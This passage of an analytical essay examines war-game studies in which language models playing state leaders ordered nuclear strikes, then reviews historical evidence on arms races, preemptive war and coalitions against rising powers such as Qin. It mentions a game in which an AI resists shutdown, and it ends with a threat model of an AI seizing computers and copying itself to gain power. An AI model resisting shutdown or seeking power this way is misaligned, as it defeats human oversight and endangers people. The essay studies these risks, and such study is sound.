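In other games the models mostly wrote about reputation and lost opportunities. Claude, playing against itself, recognised that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but still ordered a series of nuclear strikes, because rivals everywhere would take a retreat as proof that pressure worked. GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon when it was behind on the last turn of a contest over minerals, because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". In another game it ordered several strikes it called "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets", but a simulated accident then escalated them into all-out war.

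Reputation also misled the models. Gemini twice noted that GPT-5.2 tended not to carry out its threats and, just before GPT-5.2 struck, predicted that it would hold back again. GPT-5.2 interpreted Claude's habit of going further than it had announced as poor self-control, but Claude's notes show that it was often deliberate. The wartime governments Butterfield described made a similar mistake, except that here one side was underestimating a real threat.

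The reasons a model gives for a choice may not be what caused it. Payne's models had to write their assessments and forecasts before choosing an action, so the text could have influenced the choice, but the order does not prove that it did.

### How much the script decides

Several of these reasons came almost word for word from the instructions. In the scenario about an expected attack, the model's briefing said that the "window for preemptive action is closing rapidly" and that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Gemini repeated the first phrase when it launched its attack. The second claim was false in the game, since Claude held back at first and won. When Claude attacked as a rising power, it mentioned that "the scenario explicitly states" the chance might not come again. Repeating a briefing and acting on it shows that a model can follow a script, but is weaker evidence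 of how it would judge a real and ambiguous threat.

The scoring also favoured escalation. A side won by gaining enough territory, and it usually gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent. Threats against cities had less effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the conditions for winning did not take deaths into account. A concession would usually have meant losing territory, so the models' refusal to make any may have been partly good strategy.

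Different models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules cannot fully explain their behavior. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini were threatening each other's cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond a nuclear warning. Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that only the prospect of certain defeat could override, but has no access to the training details that could confirm this.

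The assigned roles make such differences harder to interpret. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and given to bravado, and some of Gemini's remarks about its own "intuitive with bravado" style repeat that description. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that its habits persisted in both roles. This is a fair but partial answer, because the 21 games were spread over seven scenarios and very few had two models facing each other under identical conditions.

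The models also had every reason to know that nothing real was at stake. Chupilkin's instructions told them that they were agents in a strategic game. In one of Payne's crises, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)", as if it were playing a board game. A model that treats a nuclear strike as a move in a game might behave very differently if it believed that people would die. It might also mistake a real crisis for another exercise, in which case its behaviour in games would be a better guide to how it would act.

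In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis to language models and to national security experts. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. The experts also knew that the crisis was imaginary, so that knowledge alone cannot explain the difference. The models in that study and the three in Payne's tournament are now out of date, and models of the same generation differed so much that it would be rash to assume their successors behave the same way.

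### Advisers and decision-makers

In nearly all these simulations the model makes the final decision. Payne writes that nobody proposes giving language models control of nuclear weapons, and expects governments to use AI for tasks such as choosing targets, judging the risk of escalation and communicating in a crisis.

An adviser can still change a decision. Suppose a leader estimates a 20 per cent chance that a rival is about to attack, and an AI system estimates 50 per cent. If the leader weights the two equally, the result is 35 per cent, just above the one-in-three threshold for striking first with exposed aircraft. Underestimates matter too. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 severely underestimated its opponent's next move 11 per cent of the time, Gemini 8 per cent and Claude 6 per cent. A government that relied on such forecasts would be caught off guard every ten or fifteen turns, perhaps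 after leaving its forces exposed.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* draws a much stronger conclusion, that no arms control agreement would be enforceable if militaries deployed the models tested so far. The experiments do not support this, because they put models in charge of countries that had no inspectors, treaties or officials who could overrule the models. Chupilkin's games even suggest that communication can help, since unenforceable messages alone cut the share of games ending in war by about a third.

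There is even less evidence about how an AI system would act on its own behalf. Payne's models played human leaders with prewritten goals and personalities, and lost nothing themselves when they were defeated. But the AI in Salib and Goldstein's game fights to avoid being shut down. A model's readiness to use nuclear weapons for an imaginary country is poor evidence of what it would do to protect itself.

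## How often arms races and bids for dominance lead to war

Most confrontations between rival states end without a war. Of 2,324 such confrontations since the early nineteenth century, 200, or about 9 per cent, killed at least 1,000 people, a common threshold for war. The crises of 1914 and 1967 are famous because they led to war, so they are a poor guide to how often rivalry ends in fighting. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by counting arms races, first strikes and bids for dominance over long periods, including the many that did not lead to war.

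### Do arms races lead to war?

The two world wars led people to opposite lessons about arms races, each drawn from a single war. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary during the naval race with Germany, said the arms race had made the First World War "inevitable". The peacemakers of 1919 agreed and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. In the 1930s Britain, France and the United States failed to outgun Germany and Japan, and the danger then seemed to be too few weapons, as History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts.

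In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each country's arms spending, took the rate of growth before the dispute, and multiplied the two countries' rates together. He counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

The gap was so large that other researchers examined the method and found serious faults. Wallace's index multiplied the two countries' rates of spending growth, so it gave 100 if each raised its spending by 10 per cent a year, but also if one raised its spending by 50 per cent and the other by 2. It could therefore mistake a one-sided build-up for a race. He never published the index, so nobody could check it. He also counted each pair of opponents in the world wars separately. By this method, a single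 war between two alliances of three countries can count as nine cases. One of his cases was the Soviet Union's attack on Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not replicate the result using disputes from 1816 to 1970. Only three of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race (23 per cent) became wars, compared with 12 per cent of the other disputes. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten.

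In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) then tested different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes. In every combination, disputes that followed a race were significantly more likely to become wars, and leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. When Sample applied Diehl's measure to a longer list of 257 disputes, the difference between those that followed a race and those that did not was too large to be plausibly due to chance. Newer data on strategic rivals, meaning states that regard each other as enemies and competitors, give a similar result, although the measure of military build-ups in those data is still provisional.

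| Data | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In the last two rows, a dispute that follows an arms race is about three times as likely to become a war as one that does not. Still, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and nine-tenths of the wars in the newer data did not follow a mutual build-up.

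Sample also found that many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had both counted as peaceful were followed by war between the same countries within five years. Counting those wars makes arms races look more dangerous, but a longer window will include more wars between hostile countries whether or not they are in an arms race.

### Rivalry as a common cause

These figures do not prove that arms races cause wars, because bitter rivals may be more likely both to arm and to fight. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 disputes are between bitter rivals and 800 are between mild ones. Bitter rivals are in an arms race half of the time, and mild ones a tenth of the time. War follows 30 per cent of the bitter disputes and 5 per cent of the mild ones, whether or not there is an arms race. War would then follow 34 of the 180 disputes with an arms race (19 per cent) and 66 of the 820 without one (8 per cent).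 That difference is close to the gap in the newer data, even though no arms race in this example caused a war.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, reduced this problem by comparing strategic rivals only with other strategic rivals, from 1816 to 1993. They also identified arms races whether or not a dispute followed. Earlier researchers had started from lists of disputes, so they could not have noticed an arms race that deterred both sides from starting a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and they found no sign that the races deterred anyone.

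This is better evidence that arms races are themselves dangerous, but not conclusive. Some rivals are more hostile than others, and a government that expects a war will arm for it. Rider (2013), in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, found that races are most likely when rivals are competing over something especially important to them, which also gives them more reason to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

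Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an arms race. Two countries may arm at the same time for unrelated reasons, and only their motives distinguish this from a race. According to Nioutsikos, research on the long rivalry between Greece and Turkey has reached a stalemate because motives are so hard to measure.

Arming by a single country may also have a different effect from a race. Across countries, a 12 per cent rise in military spending goes with a 2 per cent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later, and with no increase in the first few years. The fall is tiny, equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of conflict becoming 9.8 per cent. But it is a reason to doubt that weapons always make war more likely, and it fits Jervis's argument that the effect of arming depends on what a state buys and how its rival reacts.

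### Why preemptive wars are rare

*Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (Dan Reiter, 1995) identifies three preemptive wars among the interstate wars since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) counts 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997, so three would be less than 4 per cent of the total.

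All three are debatable as cases of preemption. In 1950 Chinese leaders feared that American troops advancing towards the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea, would go on to attack China. Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, thinks they almost certainly would not have. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a longer study with the same title, calls the 1967 war arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war of the previous hundred years, but the Israeli cabinet's motives were partly preventive.

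Lindley counted preemptive and preventive wars together, because the databases do not record how soon each attacker expected to be attacked. He included wars in which a state that accepted the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. By this measure, between 19 and 33 per cent of the 79 wars were preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. If Reiter's count is right, nearly all of those were preventive. The attackers had less than half the combined power of the states they attacked, which suggests that many were desperate.

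This method handles mixed motives poorly. A state that wants to change the existing order may also attack out of fear, as Germany arguably did in 1914, but under Lindley's rule its war would count as simple aggression. The estimate of 29 per cent could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, since a state that generally accepts the existing order may attack a particular neighbour for reasons other than fear.

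Leaders have reason to hold back from preemption. They can seldom be sure that an enemy is preparing to attack rather than taking precautions, and war brings heavy losses even to the side that strikes first. In the earlier bargaining example, the deals that both sides prefer to war cover a range of 0.2. If striking first raised either side's chance of winning by 0.05, the range would shrink to 0.1, and only an advantage of more than 0.1 would eliminate it.

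Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, concludes that first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to cause a war on their own. A smaller advantage can still contribute to a war with other causes, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept.

Political consequences can also deter a state from striking first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but she refused to let the air force strike first. Israel would need American help and might lose it if it appeared to have started the war. Levi Eshkol had given his generals a similar reason for waiting in 1967, but Israel struck first a few days later.

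Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, extends the argument from preemption to crises in general. He thinks crises almost never escalate into wars that nobody wants, because leaders take care to keep a way out. He explains in the introduction that this contradicts Schelling's view that states make threats believable by "tying their hands", for example by stationing a few troops abroad whose deaths would force them to fight. Reiter concludes that the risk of nuclear war was much lower than most people believe, even in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Betts, in contrast, lists that crisis among those that could have turned out like 1914 or worse, because American bombers and missiles were ready to launch at very short notice.

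The absence of a nuclear war is not enough to decide between them. If ten crises each had a 5 per cent chance of leading to one, the chance of avoiding it in all ten would be about 60 per cent. Reiter's evidence about how leaders behaved in each crisis is therefore more informative than the outcome.

He also cites the fighting of June 2025, in which Israel, the United States and Iran all limited their attacks. Eight months later, Israel and the United States began a much larger war against Iran. They chose that war deliberately, so it does not contradict his claim that unwanted wars are rare. But it shows that restraint in one crisis gives little protection against a later attack.

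### July 1914 and the cult of the offensive

The First World War is by far the most destructive war on Reiter's list. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. Two days later Russia, which supported Serbia, ordered its whole army to mobilise. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France before the slower Russian army was ready, and to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days. German generals therefore thought each day of Russian mobilisation reduced their chance of winning. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and declared war on 1 August when it did not.

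In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera blamed the war on the belief, common among European soldiers and politicians, that attackers would win quickly. The belief made early mobilisation seem essential, which left diplomats little time. It also made states fear a neighbour that was growing stronger, since that neighbour could conquer them quickly once the balance had shifted. Armies had an interest in promoting offensive plans to their governments, and may have convinced themselves by repeating the case for attack.

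The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that mobilisation timetables forced governments into war. In his view, Russian leaders understood that general mobilisation would very probably mean war, and they chose it, perhaps unwisely, because they had come to think that war was unavoidable.

German leaders also had a longer-term motive. They expected that within a few years industrial growth would make Russia too strong to defeat, and they feared that Austria-Hungary, their only major ally, would keep weakening. Germany's foreign minister later recalled that in the spring of 1914, before any crisis, Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, had urged a preventive war. According to RAND's *Striking First*, the Germans overestimated how fast Russia was developing, and their own military power was growing much faster than that of Russia's ally, France.

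The evidence suggests that prevention explains Germany's willingness to risk a general war better than preemption does. Belief in a first-strike advantage better explains why the crisis became a world war within a week, before governments had properly tested any mediation proposal.

James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* also finds "decidedly mixed" support for the wider theory that offensive advantages cause war. In the theory's favour, major powers have not fought a general war since nuclear weapons made conquest nearly impossible. States with a common border have also fought each other much more often than distant ones, but this is weak support because neighbours have more to quarrel about, including the border itself.

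### Coalitions against the strongest power

Theories of balancing predict that a state trying to dominate its neighbours will face a coalition. Jack Levy and William Thompson studied alliances among Europe's great powers over roughly five centuries and found that these powers often united against the strongest land power, especially when it seemed able to dominate the continent.

In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Levy and Thompson found a different pattern for the leading naval and trading power, a position Britain held in the nineteenth century. As that power grew stronger, fewer and smaller coalitions opposed it, and more states allied with it. They argue that a state with a large army can take its neighbours' territory, whereas a distant naval power is less able to do so and is usually more interested in markets. Germany's alarm at the Royal Navy is a partial exception, although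 few other states joined Germany because of it.

Europe may also be unusual. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight other cases, including the ancient Near East, India and China, the rise of Rome, and the Americas before European conquest. Balancing often failed, and one state often dominated the rest for a long time. Potential allies left the fighting to each other, disagreed about who the main threat was, or recognised it too late. When no state became dominant, it was usually because expanding states could not govern what they conquered, rather than because a coalition stopped them.

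This is strong evidence against the idea that a balance of power always restores itself. It is weaker evidence of how often balancing fails, because researchers have studied only a few such systems in detail and ancient sources leave out many failed bids for dominance.

Balancing in Europe also nearly failed. Napoleon defeated Austria in 1805 while Prussia stayed out of the war, then defeated Prussia in 1806 while Austria stayed out. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria did not all fight him at once until 1813.

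### How Qin conquered its rivals

In the fourth century BCE, Qin was one of seven major states in what is now China. It lay in the west, behind mountains and a fortified pass, so Qin could attack its neighbours more easily than they could attack it. From about 356 BCE its minister Shang Yang reorganised the state for war. Officials registered households for tax and military service, and soldiers earned land and rank by killing enemies.

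Qin's neighbours tried to unite against it. In 318 BCE an alliance of five states attacked Qin and failed. Their strategists argued for a "vertical" alliance, running north to south, against Qin. Qin's diplomats instead offered states "horizontal" alliances with Qin, often promising them a neighbour's territory. In 284 BCE several states, including Qin, together crushed Qi, the strongest state in the east. Each had reason to fear Qi, but its defeat removed the only state that could match Qin on its own.

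Later in the century another minister, Fan Ju, advised Qin's king to befriend distant states while attacking nearby ones. Qin also bribed its rivals' ministers and generals. It conquered Han in 230 BCE and then Zhao, Wei, Chu and Yan. Yan had tried to assassinate Qin's king in 227 BCE, and Qin's army took Yan's capital the next year. Qi, the farthest away, had stood aside while the others fell. It surrendered in 221 BCE with almost no fighting, and Qin's king became the first emperor of China.

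A simple example shows why delay was so harmful. Suppose one state has 3 units of power and six others have 1 each. Together the six are twice as strong. If the large state conquers one of them and takes over all its power, it has 4 units against 5. After a second conquest it has 5 against 4, so even an alliance of all the remaining states is too weak. If conquest added nothing to its power, the others could lose three members and still match it. Qin could tax and conscript the people it conquered, so it was closer to the first case.

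### Why few states balanced against the United States

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no equal. Over the next two decades it accounted for more than a third of the world's military spending, yet no major coalition formed against it. Its European allies cut their defence budgets, and many former Soviet allies joined NATO.

Distance is part of the explanation. Oceans separated the United States from every other major power, and it was not trying to annex any of them. States in Europe and Asia usually worried more about their neighbours, and the United States helped protect them against those neighbours. Russia and China had nuclear weapons, which gave them some security without allies. The size of the American lead also discouraged opposition, since a coalition would have provoked the United States long before it was strong enough to resist.

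Some scholars argue that states balanced against the United States in milder ways, which they call "soft balancing". France, Germany and Russia opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq at the United Nations, and China and Russia gradually cooperated more closely. But counting ordinary diplomatic opposition as balancing risks making the theory impossible to disprove. China's later military build-up is better evidence, because many of its new missiles and ships are suited to keeping American forces away from its coast. However, the build-up took years to become a serious challenge, and China was also reacting to Taiwan and its neighbours.

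### What separates resistance from submission

A distant power is less threatening, which helps explain why few states opposed the United States. But distance can also prolong resistance. Napoleon could not invade Britain, which kept paying for coalitions against him after its allies had lost, whereas Qin's rivals had no partner that Qin could not reach.

Divided rivals often fail to stop an expansionist power even when they are stronger in total. Each does better if another bears the losses of fighting, and the expansionist can offer each a separate peace. Coalitions last longer if their members agree on which power is most dangerous, but states in China rarely agreed on this while both Qin and Qi were strong.

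A slow rise should make resistance easier because rivals have time to arm and negotiate, but only if they use that time before the last stage, when one defeat quickly leads to another. Qin's rise took well over a century, and its neighbours often treated each gain as somebody else's problem. The final conquests took nine years.

The remaining condition is whether conquest is profitable. If a conqueror spends more on holding territory than it can extract, it gets weaker relative to its rivals as it expands. The American occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan were very expensive and added nothing to American power. Ruthless occupiers can do better. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) describes how Nazi Germany extracted large payments from the industrial economies of western Europe, even though people there hated the occupation.

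### How far data on states can inform forecasts about AI

Forecasting a war between the United States and China over AI from the historical rates at which militarised disputes become wars would probably give far too high an estimate. Most of the wars in the data took place before nuclear weapons existed, many were between minor powers, and competition over chips and software is not a militarised dispute. For example, if the two countries had three independent militarised disputes before anyone built superintelligence, the 21 per cent rate for disputes between racing rivals would imply about a 51 per cent chance of at least one war. The 8 per cent rate for other disputes would imply about a 22 per cent chance.

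The data are more useful for ruling out the simple claims that an arms race makes war inevitable, that a dangerous crisis usually leads to preemption, and that a bid for dominance reliably unites everyone else against it. Like the attacks on nuclear programmes, they also suggest that prevention deserves more attention than preemption.

These data provide little evidence about sudden jumps in power, because large shifts in power between states usually took years or decades. They also cannot rule out a rare catastrophe. If each AI race had a 2 per cent chance of ending in disaster, 20 races without one would be unsurprising.

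Reiter expects that states will not let computers, even ones with AI, decide to start wars, because leaders want to keep the ability to avoid the wrong war. This prediction is reasonable for leaders who knowingly choose whether to delegate that decision and still control their systems. It does not cover an AI system that acts against its government's wishes, or one whose advice leaders have come to follow without checking.

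For an AI system seeking power on its own behalf, the four conditions are a better guide than the percentages, and most are discouraging. Distance would offer little protection against software that could reach computers anywhere. Companies and governments are at least as divided as Qin's rivals were, and each might hope that the system would harm a competitor first. The system might also gain power within months. And if it could run copies of itself on any computers it seized, it would benefit from conquest almost immediately, without the soldiers and officials that Qin needed to control each new province.
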